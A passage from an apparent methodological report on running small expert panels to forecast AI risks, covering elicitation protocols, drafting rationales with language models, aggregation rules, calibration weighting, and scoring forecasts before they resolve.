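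On the Opus 4.1 panel, the only persona that read the question as intended started at $575,000. The model acting as mediator told the panel that one expert was "notably higher", without saying why, and that persona then cut its estimate to $275,000. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its estimate and explained that the others seemed to be including victims who don't pay. A summary should therefore give the outlier's reason along with the number. After the researchers clarified the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000, which also suggests that running a simulated panel before the human one is an easy way to find ambiguous wording.

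The riskiest use of a language model is to draft the rationale: the expert gives a number and a few words, the model turns them into a paragraph, and the expert approves it. Reading a draft takes perhaps thirty seconds, while writing one takes five minutes. But a busy expert may approve any sensible argument for her number, including one that had never occurred to her. Readers would then be arguing with the model's reasons instead of hers. If she had misread the question, they also couldn't tell from a paragraph that answered the question correctly.

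A model's explanation of its own estimate can omit what produced that estimate. The Opus 4.1 personas mentioned the $165,000 starting point in their private reasoning, but their written rationales included only phrases like "modest increases". A model drafting a rationale for an expert has even less information about where her number came from.

Drafts written by a model could also reflect the model's habits. GPT-5.1 named a technical limit on what AI could do in about 80% of its ransomware rationales, compared with 25% for the human experts. Opus 4.1 expressed real uncertainty in 31% of its rationales, compared with 66% for the experts. If models wrote the same way when drafting for experts, the drafts could include arguments the experts rarely make or omit doubts they usually mention.

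Organisers who have a model draft rationales for experts to approve should first collect each expert's own words, even if only in a ten-second recording, and keep them with the finished text. They should tell the model to add no new reasons. They can also have the model draft a few rationales from the expert's probability alone, and tell the experts about this test afterwards. If experts approve these drafts as readily as the others, their approval is not evidence that the reasons are their own.

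## How small panels run their rounds

Experts can also explain their reasoning by talking to each other, and most small panels make time for this. Usually, the organisers send out briefing material and each expert privately gives a first estimate. The group then sees and discusses the estimates, each expert privately gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine the revised figures.

### What each step prevents

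Briefing material gives everyone the same facts and definitions, so that two experts don't disagree only because one of them has seen last month's figures. It can also pull answers towards the figures it contains, as LEAP's mistaken 2% baseline may have done. Murray and colleagues, whose method for modelling AI risks comes from the research organisation SaferAI, tested whether an expert would notice false figures. They took twelve probabilities from a ransomware scenario, falsified three, rewrote the supporting arguments to match, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to review all twelve. One of the three was the chance that attackers could run their code on a victim's machines, which they raised from 50% to 85%. The specialist objected to all three false figures and suggested 60% instead of the 85%. But he knew that some of the figures might be false, and a panellist who trusts the organisers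 will probably read a briefing less suspiciously.

Private first estimates stop panellists from anchoring on whoever speaks first. If a professor opens the meeting by saying 20%, an engineer who had 60% in mind may say 40%, and nobody will find out about the 60%. The facilitator can ask about it if the engineer has already typed it into a form. Entering a number also makes each expert think about the question before hearing anyone else's answer.

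Experts tend to discover that someone has misread the question when they compare estimates. If seven say about 30% and the eighth says 90%, the eighth may know something the others don't, or may have read "some X-rays" where the question says "most". The group can usually find out which by talking for a minute.

Revising in private protects panellists from pressure to defer to status. An expert can drop a mistaken view without announcing it, and a junior panellist can keep a view that a professor has just attacked. The organisers then combine the probabilities by a rule, so the most persistent speaker can't decide the result.

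Discussion also partly replaces written reasons, though the time it saves shrinks as the panel grows. People talk much faster than they type, but only one person can speak at a time. In five minutes, four people can say a total of about 750 words or type 400. Eight people can still say only 750, but they can type 800. The larger benefit of discussion is that listeners can ask questions, such as how many points the shortage of radiologists changed an estimate by.

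### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In the classical version that *Scalable Delphi* describes, experts submit estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the outliers' reasoning, and the experts revise their estimates until the answers stabilize. The panellists never talk to each other, so they learn each other's arguments only through the written reasons. If most of them give no reasons, the experts learn little in the second round except that other people gave different numbers.

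Delphi's anonymity is the best protection against deference, since panelists don't know which estimates came from the most eminent members. But a Delphi study usually takes months, and other forms of expert elicitation can take far longer. An assessment of the risks at five US nuclear power plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but adds a discussion between rounds. Panellists use it to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and they don't have to agree at the end. Organisers usually show the estimates under code names, but anyone who defends their own estimate aloud gives up their anonymity.

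In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, experts also begin by making private judgements. A trained facilitator shows the group everyone's probability distributions and leads a discussion of the differences. The facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the group has to agree on one distribution. Someone records the evidence, the main arguments and the reasons for the final choice on a standard form, so the experts write very little.

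| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Two or more, often three | Two, with a discussion between them | One private, then one as a group |
| Anonymity | Full | Estimates only | None during the discussion |
| Time | Three to four months, in short sessions | From two hours to a month of part-time work | Usually much of a day for a few quantities |
| Writing by experts | A reason for each estimate | Often a short reason for each estimate | Very little, because someone else keeps the record |
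| Result | A summary of the last round | A calculated combination | One distribution that the group agrees on |

SHELF suits decisions that need a single input, such as the cost of a drug or the failure rate of a valve. It seems less suitable for questions about AI in 2050. If half of a panel expects a 10% chance of some outcome and the other half 60%, the group might settle on 35%, which nobody believed at the start. The form would record the split, but an official might remember only the 35%. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus in forecasts of AGI, because decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

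IDEA is therefore a sensible default for a small panel on long-term AI questions. Delphi is better when people can't speak freely in front of each other, for example because they work for competing AI companies.

### From two hours to a month

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities made an early attempt to connect tests of AI models with effects on the world. It included forecasts from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, about what models would be able to do and how this would affect society. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the DeepMind paper measured the effect on society only indirectly, through the chance that AI would be among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. A poll gives a clear answer on a known date, but people can worry about AI for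 reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked about harm more directly, in a two-hour video workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. They wanted to work out how much an AI system would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware, given the system's score on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts considered five puzzles, from one that the fastest human team had solved in seven minutes to one that had taken five and a half hours. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one the AI could solve.

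Each puzzle took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about it and entering an estimate and a short reason in a spreadsheet. They discussed the estimates for five minutes and revised them in the remaining two and a half. The organisers split the experts into two groups because people in groups larger than five tend not to contribute fully. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups.

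The organisers invited twenty experts to join the panel and offered $200 to those who could accept payment. Eleven said yes, nine came, and two of those left after the first hour. The organisers also discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. They confirmed the misreading only by talking to those two after the workshop. The published table has estimates from five people for the third and fourth puzzles.

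The panel put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Some participants said that taking the puzzles in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time. A panel can avoid this by showing the questions to each expert in a different order.

SaferAI's full method, published in December 2025, gives experts much more time. They estimate every quantity in a model of an attack, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step succeeds, at about five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, they give the four-step interval described earlier and a written reason. The organisers compare the answers and plan a discussion around the largest disagreements. Afterwards, they send everyone a summary and ask for a second set of estimates, which can be the same as the first.

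The organisers also give the experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. Murray and colleagues say a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to ransomware. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. The model had ten quantities and five levels of capability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make per round. The experts worked in their own time, apart from an online workshop between the rounds in which superforecasters led the discussion. Their written reasons averaged about 40 words, so 50 reasons would be about 2,000 words, or 100 minutes of typing, which may be why they left some boxes blank. To reduce the load, the organisers didn't ask about steps that criminals already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

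The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the AI's assumed capabilities grew. So a panel with an hour to talk should probably spend most of it on quantities and on the most capable systems.

The method also resolved an ambiguity from the two-hour workshop, where participants had wondered whether the AI had to solve a puzzle once or consistently. The later instructions specify more than nine times out of ten. A pilot with three or four people would probably reveal most such ambiguities before the real panel meets.

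### What changes with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT, had 272 experts from 37 countries, far too many for one discussion. They rated 24 risks in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. Apart from one question about their overall concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

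Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, other people's comments and an AI-written summary of the comments. The published excerpts come from comments made in the second and third rounds, and in some of them experts reply to one another. One expert quoted two others on the risk of AI performing worse for some groups than for others, then asked whether "harm" meant all the harm AI does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. A workshop facilitator could have answered in seconds, but in this study the expert would have had to wait at least until the next round, while others rated the risk under either interpretation.

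The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. The study's examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the most extreme outcomes were.

It is hard to tell how firmly the experts held their views, because the survey saved them time by filling in their earlier answers at the start of each new round. An expert whose rating stayed the same may have read the comments and kept her view, or she may just have clicked through.

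An organiser with eight experts can't get as broad a range of opinion as a large panel offers, but can make sure that all eight are answering the same question.

### When discussion only produces agreement

Some evidence suggests that discussion makes estimates more accurate. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as finding this under the IDEA protocol. The advantage of teams in the Good Judgment Project also supports this, although being in a team for months involves more than one short discussion. As with written reasons, nobody knows whether the benefit extends to forecasts for 2050.

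Organisers can easily see whether a panel's estimates have moved closer together, but this is a poor sign of accuracy. In the malware workshop, both groups had the same information and followed the same process. These are their estimates for the fourth puzzle:

| | First estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

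Discussion narrowed the range of estimates in Group A from 20 points to 5 and in Group B from 3 points to 0, but it moved the two groups further apart. Group A concluded that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware. An organiser who had run only Group B would have seen everyone answer 33% and might have thought the question was settled.

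This is weak evidence that discussion moved the groups' estimates further apart, because there were only five people. The groups already differed in their first estimates, perhaps because of who happened to be in each, and the gap narrowed by a point or two on the second and third puzzles. But the result is a good reason not to treat agreement within one small group as evidence that another group would agree.

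The workshop also shows how much of its reasoning a panel can lose if nobody takes notes. On the first four puzzles, Group A wrote 13 reasons for its 14 first estimates, while Group B wrote two for its ten. Readers know Group B's main argument largely because the organisers wrote down what its members said aloud.

Even so, some changes remain unexplained. For the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B first gave 75%, with no reason, while the other two gave 25% and 25.5%. After five minutes of discussion, this expert lowered the estimate to 30%. The expert may have realized they had misread the question, since an AI that could solve only the easiest puzzle would be unlikely to triple the criminals' success rate. Or the expert may have given in to the other two. The table has a column for the reasons behind first estimates but not for those behind revisions.

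When experts change their probabilities between rounds, a line about what changed would help readers tell whether they corrected a mistake (for example, "I thought the attackers had already got the malware working") or were being polite. "The others made good points" could be politeness, so an organiser who reads it should ask which points.

Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, people with firm views hardly changed them, even with weeks to argue. The danger that one confident speaker will supply everyone's answer is probably greatest on questions panellists have never thought about, because most of them have no settled view to defend.

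### Ninety minutes with eight experts

An organiser with eight experts, four questions and ninety minutes could use a shortened version of IDEA. This version needs two facilitators and two note-takers.

| Minutes | What happens | Where the reasons are captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | A facilitator reads out the questions and answers queries about the wording. Nobody mentions a number. | A note-taker writes down each clarification. |
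| 8–32 | Experts work alone for six minutes per question. They read the background and enter a probability. | Each expert types one line giving the main reason. |
| 32–37 | The experts take a break. Staff look for wide disagreements and possible misreadings. | |
| 37–73 | Two groups of four discuss the two most disputed questions for 12 minutes each and the other two for 6 minutes each. | Staff record the call and note who made each argument. |
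| 73–85 | Experts work alone for three minutes per question and enter a revised probability. | Each expert types one line on what changed the number, or why it stayed the same, and one on the best reason it might be wrong. |
| 85–90 | Facilitators read the main arguments back to their groups. | Experts correct anything the notes got wrong. |

Suppose a panel is answering the earlier question about software reading chest X-rays with no doctor checking the result. One expert enters 36% and writes, "Hospitals can't hire enough radiologists." In the discussion, she mentions that a doctor would still look at a sample of scans each week. The facilitator points out that the question excludes this. She lowers her estimate to 25% and writes, "I had been allowing weekly spot checks." For her objection, she writes, "A severe staff shortage could force full automation." An official who reads these three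 lines can see how she misread the question, what she now thinks, and what could prove her wrong.

Each expert types twelve lines, which takes about six minutes at ten words a line. Writing a typical LEAP paragraph for each question would take about 18 minutes. The panel produces 64 probabilities, about 1,000 typed words, and up to 10,800 words of recorded speech. Few officials will want to read the transcripts, but staff can search them when a typed line is unclear.

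Splitting the panel doubles each person's share of the discussion time, from four and a half minutes to nine. As in the malware workshop, colleagues should be in different groups, especially managers and the people who report to them. Staff should show the first estimates under code names. The facilitator can open each discussion by reading out the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates without naming anyone, so an expert with an unusual view doesn't have to defend it alone.

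In this agenda, the experts make first estimates for all four questions before any discussion, whereas in the malware workshop they finished one puzzle before starting the next. Someone who has to leave after an hour will therefore have given a number and a reason for every question. But up to an hour may pass between reading the background and discussing the last question, so the facilitator should read that question out again.

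If there is only one facilitator, keeping all eight experts together and dropping a question is better than splitting them and leaving one group without a facilitator. The organisers can also collect the private estimates the day before, which gives staff an evening instead of five minutes to find misreadings. Some busy experts won't finish theirs in time, so the organisers should keep a few minutes free for them at the start of the call.

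After the call, staff can compare the two groups' revised estimates. If the estimates for a question are far apart, the notes may show that only one group heard an important argument. Staff can then email that argument to the other group and invite its members to revise again, which should take each of them a couple of minutes.

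## Combining a handful of estimates

After panellists give their final private estimates, the organisers usually combine them into one figure using a stated rule, a step called aggregation. For small probabilities, the choice of rule can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

### Four common rules

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of panellists. The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if the number of panellists is even.

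The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25. The organisers multiply the odds of all *n* panellists, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so forecasters also call this rule log-odds averaging.

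Extremizing pushes a combined probability away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. The table uses a power of 1.5. It applies the four rules to two panellists' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, 0.1% and 20%, and then to those two plus three estimates that fall between them.

| Rule | 0.1% and 20% | 0.1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% | Same five, but 0.01% instead of 0.1% | Same five, but 40% instead of 20% |
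|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| The same, extremized | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

When probabilities are small, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. The panellist with the lowest estimate can go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without visibly changing it. That panellist has far more influence on the geometric mean of odds, which a single entry of 0% can reduce to zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) pools AI models' forecasts with a rule that returns zero whenever one forecast is zero and none is 100%. A panel's form should not accept 0% or 100%.

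People who enter 50% because they have no idea can pull the combined estimate toward 50%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran an AI forecaster five times on each question and counted failed runs as 50%, which has the same effect. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the mean drops to 86% and the geometric mean of odds to 91%, while the median stays at 95%.

### The right rule depends on where the numbers came from

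Suppose two panellists both put the chance of some event at 25%. If both based this on the same report, the combined estimate is 25%. If both began at 50% and each found independent evidence against the event, the combined estimate is 10%. If both began at 10% and each found independent evidence for it, the combined estimate is 50%.

The last two answers come from multiplying the panellists' odds and dividing by the odds they both started from. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that this is correct when both panellists are well calibrated, start from the same odds and have independent evidence. Averaging the probabilities is correct when one of several interpretations or models applies and nobody knows which.

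*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, defends the mean because its results add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each outcome a third. Log-odds averaging gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Organisers could scale the three figures up to total 100%, but then the forecast for the first outcome would depend on whether they had also asked about the others.

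Commenters on the post replied that the question is empirical, and that the median and log-odds averaging had consistently beaten the mean on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Agentic Forecasting* found no consistent advantage for log odds when pooling repeated runs of one AI system. The mean does guarantee a Brier score no worse than the average of the panellists' scores. None of this evidence comes from small panels forecasting decades ahead, so a cautious organiser would choose a rule before seeing the individual estimates, and would publish those estimates too.

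One commenter gave an example in which the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether an outlying estimate is mistaken. Nine people give an event a 1 in 100 million chance, and a tenth gives it 1 in 10. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth person is confused. But if it is catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, the tenth person may be the only one who looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus.

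The 0.1% in the table raises the same problem. That panellist may know something the others don't, or may have meant 10% and typed "0.1" into a box that already had a percent sign. If it was a slip, correcting it would raise the five-person mean from 7.6% to 9.6%, the median from 5% to 10%, and the geometric mean of odds from 3.3% to 8.0%. Without a written reason from the panellist, the organisers can't tell whether the figure is a mistake.

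### Why push a forecast away from 50%?

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremizing improved a large group's forecasts of international events. The first reason applies to the mean. If the best possible estimate is 99%, people can err upwards by only one percentage point but downwards by many, so their mean answer ends up too low.

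Their second reason also applies to the median and to log-odds averaging. A sensible forecaster who knows she is missing information keeps her estimate closer to 50%. If everyone says 60% based on different facts, someone who had all the facts could be much more confident.

The second argument fails if all the panellists have the same facts. Overconfidence also weakens it, and Baron and colleagues mention cases where the best power was below one, which pulls the forecast towards 50%.

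### Weighting people by a test

Organisers can also use a weighted mean to make some panellists' estimates count for more. They multiply each estimate by a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and sum the results. Giving the panellist who said 20% twice the weight of each of the others raises the mean of the original five from 7.6% to 9.7%.

Organisers can set the weights by judgement. For the review that prompted Samotsvety's update, Epoch AI asked each of its staff how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem, and turned the answers into weights. Organisers who know that a forecast rests on a misreading can give it no weight, as in the two-hour malware workshop.

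Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, doesn't require experts to give reasons. The organisers ask them test questions from their own field, with answers that the organisers already know or will soon find out. For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall in the lowest band, nine in each middle band and one in the highest.

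The calibration score measures how far the results depart from that pattern:

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band, and *p* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%). The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. These are the scores for 20 questions if the misses fall equally above and below the expert's ranges and the rest fall equally on either side of her medians:

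| True values outside the 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

Analysts multiply the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so experts gain little by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a billion. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The calibration score falls so steeply as misses increase that an expert with six misses gets more than 700 times the weight of one with ten, if their ranges are equally narrow.

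Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, looked at 33 studies that had used the classical model since 2006. Their fairest test weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, performance-weighted forecasts did slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

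Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the weights reward honest answers. The table suggests why they might not, since an expert whose ranges caught all 20 true values could raise her score by giving two ranges that she knew were wrong. Clemen also questioned whether performance weights keep their advantage on questions that weren't used to set them. In Clemen's own check, they won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke report that two later analyses by Lin and Cheng disagreed, and argue that these checks were unfair to the method. The checks left out one question at a time, and leaving out a question that an expert did badly on raises her weight in the forecast for that same question.

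*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that the early comparisons judged the method by its own scoring formula. The best reply is Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of the older studies, which Colson and Cooke describe. On questions not used to set the weights, the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the median of the equally weighted one 74% of the time. So the method probably works for the engineering and health questions that people mostly use it for.

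Suitable test questions for AI in 2050 are hard to find. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the classical method probably needs more than ten. At five minutes each, ten questions would take 50 minutes of an expert's hour. Organisers could ask about next month's benchmark scores or next quarter's spending on data centres, but employees of AI companies may already know some of the answers. 80,000 Hours also warns that skill at short-range questions may not carry over to questions about 2050.

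The answers to these questions would also depend on one another. If AI progress suddenly speeds up, an expert may underestimate ten benchmarks because of a single mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. A test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

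### Eight forecasts from January 2023

Samotsvety's AGI forecasts show what a combined figure can hide even when the organisers publish every number. The last two columns of the table give the years by which each forecaster thought AGI had a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving. The table leaves out the 10% years.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
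| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |
| **Mean** | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 | 2164 |

The choice of rule hardly changes the three probabilities. The geometric mean of odds gives 30%, 63% and 82%, and the medians are within three percentage points of the means.

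It matters more for the years. The mean 50% year is 2041, but six of the eight forecasters gave a year before 2040, and the median is 2038. Without F9, the mean would be 2038.7. F9 may have had the best argument on the panel or may have read the definition of AGI more strictly than the others. A reader can't tell which, so they can't decide whether to give F9's forecast less weight.

The mean 90% year of 2164 averages only six people, because F1 and F6 put the chance of AGI ever arriving below 90% and so gave no year. Five of the eight would put the probability of AGI by 2164 below 90%. The median across all eight, counting "never" as later than any date, is 2225.

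Averaging the years that experts give can also produce an answer that they find implausible. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. It is safer to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, then take the median of the resulting distribution.

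In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging medians produced errors about 1.46 times as large as averaging distributions. The choice of method makes little difference to Samotsvety's 50% year, since interpolating linearly between each person's answers and then averaging the probabilities gives 50% in 2040 or 2041.

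Samotsvety also published intervals, which are easy to misread. The "95% CI" for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059. According to a footnote, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the eight answers, so it measures how much the forecasters differed from each other. It doesn't mean the group was 95% sure AGI would arrive between those years, since its members gave an average chance of 19% that AGI would not arrive by 2100. F9's answer of 2060 falls just outside the interval. For the 90% year, the same calculation gives an interval that starts in 2008, fifteen years before the group met.

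The interval for the 50% year reflects how much the experts' answers differ, so it can narrow without anyone learning more about AI. Dropping F9 would shrink it from 35 years to 21, and if all eight experts had copied the same published answer, its width would be zero.

### How many opinions do eight people have?

Averaging works best when people's mistakes are unrelated and partly cancel out. If two panellists' errors have a typical correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* people is worth this many independent ones:

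effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight estimates is only as accurate as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Increasing the panel to 20 people raises this only to 1.9, so an organiser would gain more from adding one person who had learned about AI in a different way.

Nobody can calculate the correlation for AGI forecasts, since none has resolved. But most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read Carlsmith's report and spent time using the AI systems of the day. According to a footnote, the 2030 forecast depends significantly on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, and AGI would be roughly 20% more likely if China did neither. If all eight forecasters relied on similar analysis of Taiwan, one error in it could have shifted all their forecasts.

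The spread of the estimates doesn't show whether the experts share an error. Two experts can read the same mistaken report and still differ by thirty percentage points about what follows from it. Eight experts who agree may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would be strong evidence, or may have heard it from the same person.

Shared sources also make it hard to know whether to extremize. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study panels in which each extra expert adds less new information than the last. Their method multiplies the average's distance from the experts' common starting point by a factor, which is 1.6 for eight people. Applying it to log odds goes beyond their paper, but it shows how much the result depends on that starting point. If Samotsvety's members had all started from 50%, the combined forecast for 2030 would fall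 from 30% to 21%. If they had started from the 10.5% that Laplace's law gives when counting from 1956, it would rise to 48%. If they had absorbed the same arguments from each other, it should probably stay at 30%.

Only the panellists can say how they arrived at their numbers. An organiser who has no time for written reasons can still ask them a question that takes less than a minute to answer by typing: "What number did you start from, and which two sources changed it most?"

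Suppose that six of ten experts cite the same report as their source and all give 60%, while the other four cite different sources and give 20%. The plain mean is 44%. Counting the six as one person gives 28%. This gives the six too little weight if some of them checked the report's figures for themselves, so the organisers should ask whether they did.

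## Judging forecasts before the answer is known

An organiser who wants to give better forecasters more weight has to find out who they are. Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule such as the Brier score can help. Its simplest version counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. (The accountability experiment described earlier used a version that doubles the score.) Suppose a panellist thinks an event has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, she will score 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and says 80%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse. Her expected score is best when she reports what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

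LEAP scores quantile forecasts with a rule that has the same property. For the 25% point, the rule penalizes each unit of overestimate three times as heavily as a unit of underestimate, and for the 75% point it does the reverse. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can undo this incentive for honesty, because they give people a reason to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

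A forecast for 2050 can't be scored until the outcome is known. Organisers who can't wait that long have to judge the forecaster by their record on short-term questions, their answers to near-term questions connected with the long-term one, or their predictions of what other skilled people will say.

### Past records and early signs

Judging forecasters by their past record assumes that skill at short-term questions carries over to distant ones, which is doubtful for AI. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress on several questions, including whether AI would help to solve a famous mathematical problem, but faster growth in AI investment. These correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. Still, giving the more accurate people extra weight would have slightly lowered the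 forecast for mathematics, about a year before AI started solving such problems.

Choosing forecasters by their past record can also favour conventional thinkers. Most things change little over a few months, so someone who seldom expects change can build a good record. A panel chosen this way may be badly suited to judging whether AI will transform the economy.

Near-term questions can be closer to the subject. For the question about software reading chest X-rays in 2040, an organiser might ask whether a regulator will approve unsupervised reading by the end of next year. This works only if the early event helps predict the later one, and *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive.

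The forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when AI will match humans, largely because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmark scores. They could still make identical forecasts of next year's scores. Epoch AI gives this example in its review of a survey that 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, took around the start of 2025. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so a year of results gave no reason to trust either group's long-term forecasts more.

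Early questions reward conformity in a different way. The organisers choose the indicators, so a panellist whose theory concerns something else can't earn credit for it. If the background notes include a trend line, extending it is also the safest answer for everyone.

### Scoring people against each other

Peer-prediction questions ask panellists to predict each other's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to look hard for the truth can best predict its median by doing the same.

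The researchers tested the incentive on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery picked the winners.

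| Basis for the prizes | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five quantiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so a more negative number is better. The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average error. On the middle forecast, people scored against superforecasters did as well as people scored against outcomes, and both groups beat the lottery group. People scored against outcomes did better on all five quantiles combined (p = 0.03). That second measure is hard to interpret because it adds up each quantile's squared distance from the truth, which favours people who give five nearly identical values over people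 who honestly give a wide range.

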